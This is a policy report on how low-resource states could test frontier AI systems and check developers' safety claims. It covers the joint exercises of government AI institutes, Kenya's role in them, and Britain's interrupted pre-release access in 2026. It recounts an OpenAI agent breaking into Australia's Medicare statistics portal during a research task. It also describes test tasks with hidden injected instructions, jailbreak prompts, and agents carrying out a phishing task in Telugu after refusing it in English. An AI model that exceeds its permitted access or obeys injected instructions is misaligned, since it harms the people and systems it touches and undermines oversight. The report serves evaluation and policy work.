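# Shared technical capacity for low-resource states to test frontier AI systems and verify developers' safety claims

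## What independent testing of a frontier AI system requires

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train such systems, and people in nearly every country use them. The company that trains a system, its developer, also runs most of the tests on it, decides which outsiders may test it, and publishes its own safety report on the system's risks, tests and safeguards. Some governments have set up AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI, so that they don't have to take these reports on trust. Most governments have not, and whether they could test these systems by pooling their efforts depends on what the testing involves.

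Australia trains no frontier AI system, and an incident in 2026 showed why a state in that position might want its own evidence. In June an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI's security staff had a written record of this by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address that takes security tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's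 own AI institute heard nine days later.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model reached patient-level records, but this was OpenAI's account of its own logs. Australian staff could confirm the security flaw in their own portal, but the record of what the agent had done, and on whose instructions, was in California. The agent was also internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so tests of the products sold in Australia might well have missed the behaviour.

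In November the Australian government announced a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. The country's AI institute would carry out the checks. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked who would do this work: "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Australia is rich and already has an AI institute. The question is harder for a low-resource state, meaning one without the staff, computing power, money or model access to test frontier AI systems on its own.

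### Four different jobs

"Testing AI" can mean at least four different tasks. Their requirements differ enough that a state might be able to do one of them next year but never be able to do another.

One form of independent testing is to test a released model in local languages and local uses. This requires only black-box access, which means sending prompts to the model and reading its answers, and anyone can buy such access to most commercial models. The expensive part is the human work. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how evaluators in India adapted a well-known English test of social bias. The original test covers age, gender, race, religion and several other categories, but not caste. Before the first experiment, the evaluators revised the question templates by hand, had human annotators check them for relevance,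 translated them into seven Indian languages by machine, and had human translators check the result. They also needed new metrics before they could begin.

Computing power matters less than one might expect. If a model is available only through the developer's interface, it runs on the developer's machines and the tester pays a fee. If it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the tester has to supply the chips. Dias gives figures for both from HELM, a Stanford comparison of 30 models across 42 scenarios. The fees for the closed models came to $38,001. The open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models), or more than two years on one GPU running continuously. HELM dates from 2022, so the prices are old, and a ministry that wants to check one model in one language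 needs only a small fraction of these resources.

Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer networks or do something similarly dangerous is much more demanding. The fullest public description of this work is the British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025. Its staff use automated question sets; agent tasks, such as finding text hidden on a target computer; red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model; and studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only, for example, internet search. A first automated pass takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, manual testing takes another week or two, and full red-teaming with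 human studies can take several weeks.

Black-box access to the finished product is not enough to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal is evidence only about the safeguard, and the model may still be capable of giving the explanation. The institute therefore wants a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version for release, a way to switch the safeguards off and on, and the means to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples the tester chooses. It also wants regular talks with the developer's own testers and a way to keep its questions confidential, for instance through a guarantee that the developer will not log them. White-box access would go beyond this by letting testers examine or change the model's internals.

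The tester has to be able to keep secrets, because both the unreleased model and the findings about misuse are sensitive. The British institute gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and limits access to named people. A body with twenty member governments would need rules at least as strict.

Evaluators in poorer countries have so far lacked this sort of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings between late 2022 and the end of 2025. None of the projects documents access to the internals of a proprietary system, or to a version of a model before release, so their findings came after the developer had decided to release.

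Reviewing a safety report takes almost no computing power, because nobody has to run the model. Reviewers do need to know evaluation well enough to notice when a report omits how hard the testers tried, what they counted as a pass, or whether they tested the version the company released. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that drew on consultations with 23 experts, helps outsiders judge whether a report gives enough detail on what the developer tested, how it ran the tests, and how the results influenced its decisions. A small group of skilled reviewers could do this work for many countries at once, because they all receive the same report. Reviewers can show that a report lacks detail or is illogical, but they can't tell from the report alone that a number in it is false.

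Verification means checking whether a specific claim by a developer is true, using evidence the developer does not control. The claim might be that a company kept certain material out of its training data, that outsiders could not steal its model's weights, or that its agent opened no patient records. Prompting the model cannot settle any of these claims. Verifiers have to examine logs, training records and buildings, and interview employees. This work requires security engineers and auditors to interpret the evidence, and lawyers to secure access to it. Verification often needs only modest computing power, but it requires deeper access than any other form of testing.

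*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the agreement between a developer and the evaluators working inside it settle access rights, security and information handling, the evaluators' independence, and legal protection. Without clear access rights, a developer might narrow a review that has started to find problems. Security terms might include company-managed devices, escorts and activity logs. These terms are in tension with access rights, because a developer that controls an evaluator's laptop and notes also controls much of the evidence.

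A foreign government must also deal with the law of the host state, where the developer is based. Dias points to the American Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars companies from handing personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a legal-assistance treaty or a special agreement is in place. The Act could prevent officials from Australia as well as Malawi from reading certain kinds of records at OpenAI.

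### What makes an evaluation independent

An outsider can do any of these jobs without being independent. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three conditions. First, the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. Second, they can run and repeat the tests themselves (not every participant in government institutes' joint tests has run them). Third, their institution lasts long enough to keep testing as models change.

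Adan and colleagues treat all three as necessary, but an evaluator might have one without the others. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, designed a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers controlled the design, but nothing on record shows that they could renew the credits and test the next model. Depending on a company for access may also give researchers a reason to avoid findings that could cost them that access, though there is no suggestion that OpenAI interfered.

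Testers who are free to publish can still withhold some material. In a post that the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's AI institute argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as weapons-related test questions and working methods for getting round safeguards.

For a single evaluation there is a published yardstick. AEF-1, which Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator should have:

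- technical access, which means at the very least open-ended queries to the model and ideally its internals as well;
- enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing, because a tester who can afford exactly one run can't follow up a strange result;
- enough time for a thorough assessment, which is often the scarce thing when a release date is close;
- analytic autonomy, so that the evaluator and not the developer decides the scope, the methods and the way the results appear;
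- transparency about its methods, so that readers can judge the result.

Eight of the twelve projects had an African evaluator whose position Adan and colleagues could compare with this list. None of these projects documents every condition, though Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass. The two that came closest, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African project on sentiment in local languages, fell short because they lacked money, not because a provider restricted them.

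AEF-1 has a gap that matters for poorer states. It applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access, so a team could meet every condition in March and lose its access in April. Adan and colleagues' definition covers this by requiring continuity, which is the part of the definition that project grants and free credits are worst at providing.

### How far most states are from this

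Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa for the Partnership on AI brief, and many named the lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Three quarters of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and another 15% are in China. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. Renting GPUs from Google's cloud costs from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest.

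Twenty interviews can't establish how common each obstacle is, though, and the emphasis on chips is probably too strong for testing that needs little compute. Sunbird's main experiment took about 20 GPU-hours. Adan and colleagues also describe a fetal ultrasound study, led from Barcelona, that ran on a single consumer-grade GPU. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for it but had no part in the design or analysis. They lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, none of which a shipment of GPUs would have supplied. Chips become the main constraint when a state wants to run large open-weight models itself.

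Dias also found that technical evaluation requires people who know machine learning, coding and statistics, and that local testing requires social scientists, lawyers and specialists in the field of use as well. Training these people is expensive, public budgets are small, and good staff tend to leave for better pay in richer countries. Data-protection law can be another obstacle. One research organisation in Kenya had to adopt federated learning, a costly technique that leaves data on local devices, because simpler anonymisation did not satisfy the rules.

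Regulating foreign AI companies also carries political risk. The EU faced tariff threats over its AI Act, which places obligations on foreign companies. Dias expects that a developing country with similar rules could face similar pressure, with much less leverage to resist it, especially if it depends on foreign aid. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that Australia is planning standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. A small, poor state that made the same demand alone, however, would face the risk of retaliation by itself, which is an argument for states to make such demands jointly.

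*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, with contributors from several continents, grades what 24 countries have in place on 22 indicators. It uses public documents up to the end of August 2026 and counts the top two of five grades as "relatively stable arrangements". Fewer than 40% of the countries reached that level for red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing, while more than 40% did for independent verification and compliance review, and about a quarter did for incident reporting.

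These numbers almost certainly give too favorable a picture of the world as a whole, because 13 of the 24 countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. The verification indicator is also lenient. It counts, among other things, national schemes for accrediting the certifiers of management systems, which is quite different from checking a claim about a frontier model. But the researchers could record only what governments had made public, and they note that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it.

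### Checking a 2% claim

France's AI institute advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise to begin with the decision that the test should inform. Suppose, then, that a health ministry is deciding whether to put a chatbot on its public advice line. The developer claims that at most 2% of harmful requests in the national language get a harmful answer. The ministry has black-box access and wants to check. (The case is hypothetical; the arithmetic is not.)

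If the true rate were exactly 2%, each prompt would have a 98% chance of a harmless answer, and *n* independent prompts would have a chance of 0.98ⁿ of producing no harmful answer at all. The tester wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean result would be a real surprise if the claim were false:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So 149 prompts without a failure support the claim at 95% confidence. If the test allows one harmful answer, it needs 236 prompts, and if it allows two, it needs 313. The tester has to decide how many prompts to run and how many failures to allow before starting. A tester who plans to run 149 prompts, sees a failure at prompt 90 and then extends the test to 236 gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the chance of wrongly accepting the claim above 5%. This is one reason to copy the AI Security Institute, which documents and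 approves its methods, and even a draft of the report, before it gets access to a model.

One harmful answer in the 149 prompts does not refute the claim either. A model with a true rate of 1%, well below the limit the developer claimed, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers to 149 prompts. To reject the claim with the same confidence, the tester would need at least seven harmful answers. A result of one to six is inconclusive, and the tester would need to run more prompts.

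Suppose the country has ten languages. Good behaviour in one is no evidence about another, so the ministry needs 149 prompts in each. With only 149 prompts spread over all ten, about 15 per language, a clean result would show only that the rate in any one language was below roughly 18%. Even with 149 prompts per language, if the ministry publishes a separate verdict for each and the model's true rate is just above the threshold in all ten, the chance that at least one language passes by luck is about 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 263 prompts per language.

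Somebody also has to read the answers. Automated judges, which are themselves language models, would be the cheap solution, but in a joint test of AI agents by government institutes in 2025 they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, as Adan and colleagues report. Assume instead that two native speakers read every answer and take three minutes each:

| Test | Answers | Readings by native speakers | Hours |
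|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 149 | 298 | 15 |
| Ten languages | 1,490 | 2,980 | 149 |
| Ten languages, at most a 5% chance of any lucky pass | 2,630 | 5,260 | 263 |
| Ten languages, ten ways of making each request | 14,900 | 29,800 | 1,490 |

In the second row, that is one working day for each of twenty people. The harder part for the ministry is finding two suitable readers in each language, writing a scoring guide that means the same thing in all ten, settling disagreements, and repeating the work when the developer updates the model. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the readers miss half of the harmful answers, finding none in 149 prompts supports only the claim that the rate is at most 4%, and the ministry needs 299 prompts to get back to 2%.

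All of this assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the harmful requests the ministry cares about, but no complete list of those requests exists. Fifteen requests in ten rewordings each make 150 prompts, but if the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to what fifteen independent prompts would provide. Prompts translated from English have a different problem, because they test for the harms that English speakers thought of. A set that omits caste abuse, or the kinds of fraud common in Southeast Asia, can produce a perfect score without measuring the danger people face. Adding more prompts with the same gaps makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

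The result depends just as much on how hard evaluators try to get harmful answers. The developer's 2% might hold for plainly worded requests but fail badly when a user claims to be a doctor, splits the question into harmless-looking pieces, or mixes two languages. Elicitation means trying to bring out what a model can be made to do. The last row of the table gives an idea of how much testing this takes when evaluators make each request in ten ways and count it as a failure if any of the ten gets through. Even without rewording, if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a user who asks 35 times has about an even chance of getting the harmful answer, although the developer's claim is still true.

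A test sample, however large, cannot prove that the tester tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. The British institute, which said it had one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated actor might get out of a model.

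## Joint testing by government AI institutes and Kenya's part in it

A ministry that can't do this work alone might turn to governments that already do it. The AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, which belong to an international network, have published three joint tests of AI models. One member, Kenya, is a lower-middle-income country, and its part in these tests is the best evidence so far of what a poorer state gets from testing jointly with richer ones.

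### The network and what its members owe each other

Britain and the United States announced the first AI institutes at a summit in Britain in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were also possible members. Two American cabinet secretaries announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final member instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the think tank CSIS.

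Members of the network have very few obligations to each other. Its founding texts are a statement of intent and a mission statement rather than a treaty, and no member has to join a test. The United States helped lead the first exercise and did not take part in the third. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions continued.

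In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain's institute took over as coordinator. The UK government attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

### November 2024: the pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept". The network's other seven members gave "input", but the published report doesn't identify them. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, using multiple-choice questions that a computer can score. The model did substantially better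 in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in that analysis.

The institutes also learned from the early exercises that small changes in method can greatly change the result. This is a good reason to run the same test in several places, much as measurement laboratories check their instruments against each other.

### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise had one strand on languages and one on cybersecurity. Singapore and Japan led the language strand, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. This strand tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full set had 699 prompts per language, of which 251 were attempts to trick the model into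 ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.

Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then staff from the institutes judged the answers in the languages they had taken on. If the two disagreed, the human verdict counted.

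On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and acceptance rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Results were weakest for jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models also differed by as much as 31 points in some categories. Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so a ministry choosing between the models can't tell which one did better.

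The scorers' location also affected the scoring. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt could no longer test for infringement.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran its tests. France supplied a benchmark of its own, and Japan and Korea translated test material.

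### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise tested agents and again had two strands. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The strand added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The agents used simulated tools so that no real person could be harmed.

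Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger, and the agent had to ignore it. The rest involved no malicious intent, but the request was vague or risky. For example, if a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file and one contained a password, the agent had to leave that one out or ask first.

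Singapore's institute ran a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one as agents. Two other models judged the runs, and the institutes' staff labelled them by hand. Across the nine languages, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it couldn't get a tool to work on a harmless task. That happened in roughly 30% of the harmless tasks in English. In Farsi, by contrast, agents often started on a harmful task but lacked the skill to finish it, so the Farsi reviewers expected models to become less safe in the language as they became more capable in it.

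Each model also ran only once in each language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. The larger model passed 50.6% of tasks in Kiswahili and 57.1% in English, and that gap could be due to chance. The drop of about 25 points in Telugu is much harder to explain by chance.

One of Kenya's tasks was the clearest example of a safeguard failing when a request was translated. The agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and use a fake link to get a customer to change the PIN for M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

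In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. Staff from Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes. *International joint testing exercise*, the summary by the British institute (UK AISI), reports that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A small team with no one to read the transcripts could easily mistake a broken test for an incapable model.

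Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by October 2026. The network instead completed its first guidance for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting a model's abilities and keeping logs. Members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

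### Where automated judges failed

Having people read the answers is the expensive part of testing in local languages, so a poor state has the most to gain from a reliable automated judge. In the agent tests, the two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of runs, depending on the judge and the language. In most categories of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's own count, which differs slightly from the main one, put disagreement in Kiswahili at 38% for one judge and 42% for the other.

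The judges usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In another of Kenya's tasks, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and talk a customer through a payment code. One judge correctly failed the agent in English but wrongly passed it in Telugu; human reviewers had found that it completed the harmful task in both languages. A government that relied on such a judge would tend to overestimate a system's safety.

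The ranking of the three worst languages is less certain. Australia's reviewers reported disagreement of 34% to 65% in Mandarin, worse than Kenya's figures for Kiswahili and mostly outside the range in the main findings, perhaps because those findings leave out runs that humans could not classify. In the chat tests five months earlier, disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), while Kiswahili was at 5% or below. A judge that is reliable for chat answers in one language may therefore still fail on agents in that language, so testers would have to check it against human readers for each new kind of test.

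### Who controlled the tests

Adan and colleagues focus mostly on who controls an evaluation. In their framework, PAAI, the four things to examine are power, access, adequacy and independence.

Adan and colleagues divide power over testing into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, how it is scored and how results are interpreted. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. They further divide design authority into framework authority, which is writing the rules of a test, and content authority, which is supplying tasks or translations under somebody else's rules.

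Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets resources, including how long they last and whether the evaluator runs the model itself or works on outputs from others. Adequacy covers rigour and fit with the place where people will use the system. Independence is the evaluator's capacity, already described, to judge freely, repeat tests and continue its work.

The two kinds of power combine into four configurations. A team with neither, or with only a share in the design, supplies labour or data for other people's tests, which Adan and colleagues call extractive collaboration. A team that designs a test but doesn't control the resources it runs on is in dependent innovation. A team that designs the test and at least partly controls the resources has constrained independence, limited by money or staff. In the fourth configuration, execution without design, an institute runs tests that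 others devised, as the EU's AI Office did in the agent exercise.

Adan and colleagues chose their twelve African projects from more than 200 sources, 47 of which they examined closely. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive collaboration** | | | |
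| Network's language exercise | External | External | None |
| Network's agent exercise | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of medical models and African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona fetal ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |
| **Dependent innovation** | | | |
| Uhura, a test in six African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
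| AfroBench, 64 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan-led review of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| **Constrained independence** | | | |
| Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | African-led | Partial | Partial |
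| Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in South African languages | African-led | African-led | High |

If poverty were the whole explanation, the rich members of the network should hold both kinds of authority. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in every exercise it joined, which gave 29 records. Seven of these are blank, because the pilot report has names only for its three leaders. The other 22 add up as follows, counting only the exercises in which an institute has a known role:

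| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or added to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Britain (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States and Japan (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | none | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | none | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | none | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU | none | 1 of 2 | none |
| Kenya | none | none | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | none | none | none |

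Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next, but only in design. In February 2025 its staff labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the chapter on that language. By July they had also written ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. These were the only tasks in the set of 156 written from scratch for the exercise, and they added frauds that matter in Kenya. But Singapore's institute ran them, under its own scoring framework.

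The Australian, French and South Korean institutes also helped design the agent exercise, though they did not lead it. All three ran models, and there is no record that Kenya did. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of both reports, but Adan and colleagues found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. They recommend that each participant receive model access and computing power directly and lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring. They also recommend written access terms that last several years, checks of automated judges in every language, and freedom for participants to publish separately.

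### How well the argument holds up

National income can't be the only reason an institute ends up without infrastructure authority. Canada is a rich country with its own AI institute, and it too has no record of running a model in any exercise. Its staff translated, labelled and analysed, much as Kenya's did. Seah and colleagues also credit Canada with the Telugu chapter of the agent report, which Adan and colleagues leave out of their summary of Canada's role.

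Published reports don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a different role. Nine institutes have little reason to all pay to run the same models if one can do it for everybody, and staff who speak Kiswahili may well have been the scarcer resource. Some things may also have happened without anyone recording them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to interview participants. The remedy depends on whether an institute chose its role. One that chose to specialise may need only a guarantee that it can run tests when it wants to, while one that had no choice needs computers and engineers.

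Adan and colleagues report that design authority alone never raised independence above "partial" in the African projects. This main finding is weaker than it looks, because their coding rules made a higher score impossible. A team that controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone could withdraw counts as partly independent, and only a team that also controls execution can score "high". Adan and colleagues concede only that the link between infrastructure authority and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The useful information in the table is the number of projects with design authority alone.

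The boundary between dependent innovation and constrained independence is also blurry. Under the study's rule, free credits from a technology company count as partial infrastructure authority. The study codes Lelapa, which used Microsoft credits, as partial, but it codes Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as external even though they also relied on credits. If those three were also coded as partial, they would move from dependent innovation to constrained independence.

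Adan and colleagues also suggest that the automated judges did worst on the languages of the participants with the least control over the judges. They don't claim that one caused the other, and poor training in a language is probably enough to explain most of the errors. The developer of one of the two judges in the agent tests claimed support only for English. Singapore, which had more control than anyone over the agent tests, did the Hindi analysis itself, and the worst language in the earlier exercise was Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader. Still, a Kenyan team with control of the judge would have had more chance to notice and fix the errors.

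Even if these objections are right, after two exercises Kenya had experienced staff, published work and a say in the tasks, but no documented way to run the same tests on next year's models.

### Repeating a test alone

Joint testing has already given small states useful materials. The prompts from the language exercise, their translations and the software used to run them are all public. The reports explain how to label answers and where translation goes wrong, which could save a new team months. States outside the network can use these too, but they miss the discussions in which members decide what counts as a failure.

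Kenya could probably use these materials to repeat the language exercise in Kiswahili now. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. Two models answering 699 prompts each would produce 1,398 answers. If two people each spent three minutes reading every answer, as in the hypothetical ministry's test, they would need about 140 hours between them. The team would also need an engineer to run the software and someone to settle disagreements.

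The agent exercise would be harder to repeat. Seah and colleagues don't name the models, so an outside team could rerun the method but couldn't check the numbers. A translated tool's names and values have to match every task that uses it, and mismatches caused some of the failures in 2025. Testing the closed models would require paid access, which the provider could end. Because the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili, people would have to read each agent's whole sequence of actions, which takes longer than reading a chat answer.

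Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, according to Adan and colleagues, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. A richer member can also draw on more outside help. For the language exercise, the Australian Department of Industry used experts from five research organisations, including the national science agency and a university institute, according to its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A small state would need similar help, perhaps from a university group at home or engineers on call from another institute.

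Even a state with all of this could repeat only the kind of test that the network has run. Most of the models in the three exercises were open-weight, and there is no record of any participant receiving an unreleased model through them. An institute can test a system before its release only if the developer agrees or a law compels the developer to allow it.

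## Access to models: Britain's 2026 interruption and Europe's legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. But the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Parliamentarians asked about such powers twice in 2025, and both times ministers answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

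The arrangement worked for more than two years. In 2024 the British and American institutes signed an agreement that covered joint testing and sharing access to models, and late that year they jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. In April 2026 the British institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

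### How the interruption unfolded

Results like that one worried the American government, which began trying to limit who could use the newest models. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew them, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

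On 1 September Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received the model before release. Anthropic had not done this before, as Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and it gave no public reason.

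The British government did not complain in public. Its Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Astra came out on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI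 declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The two companies had released three more models on 22 September. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the institute would not get these either, though neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the British institute test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
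| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its ban and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to the newspaper's account, which Butcher (2026) relays in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of President Trump and of two companies did not immediately respond to questions.

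Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption may have been longer. By 11 October Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. Butcher attributes Anthropic's withholding of that model to the White House's request, but the earlier reports do not establish Anthropic's reason. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with Astra before the British tests began.

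It is also unclear how much Britain missed, because the reports of the reversal don't say whether the institute later tested the models it had missed. It could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on. The institute lost the chance to find a problem before release. It also lost access to Mythos 5.1, the version that would have shown more of the model's abilities.

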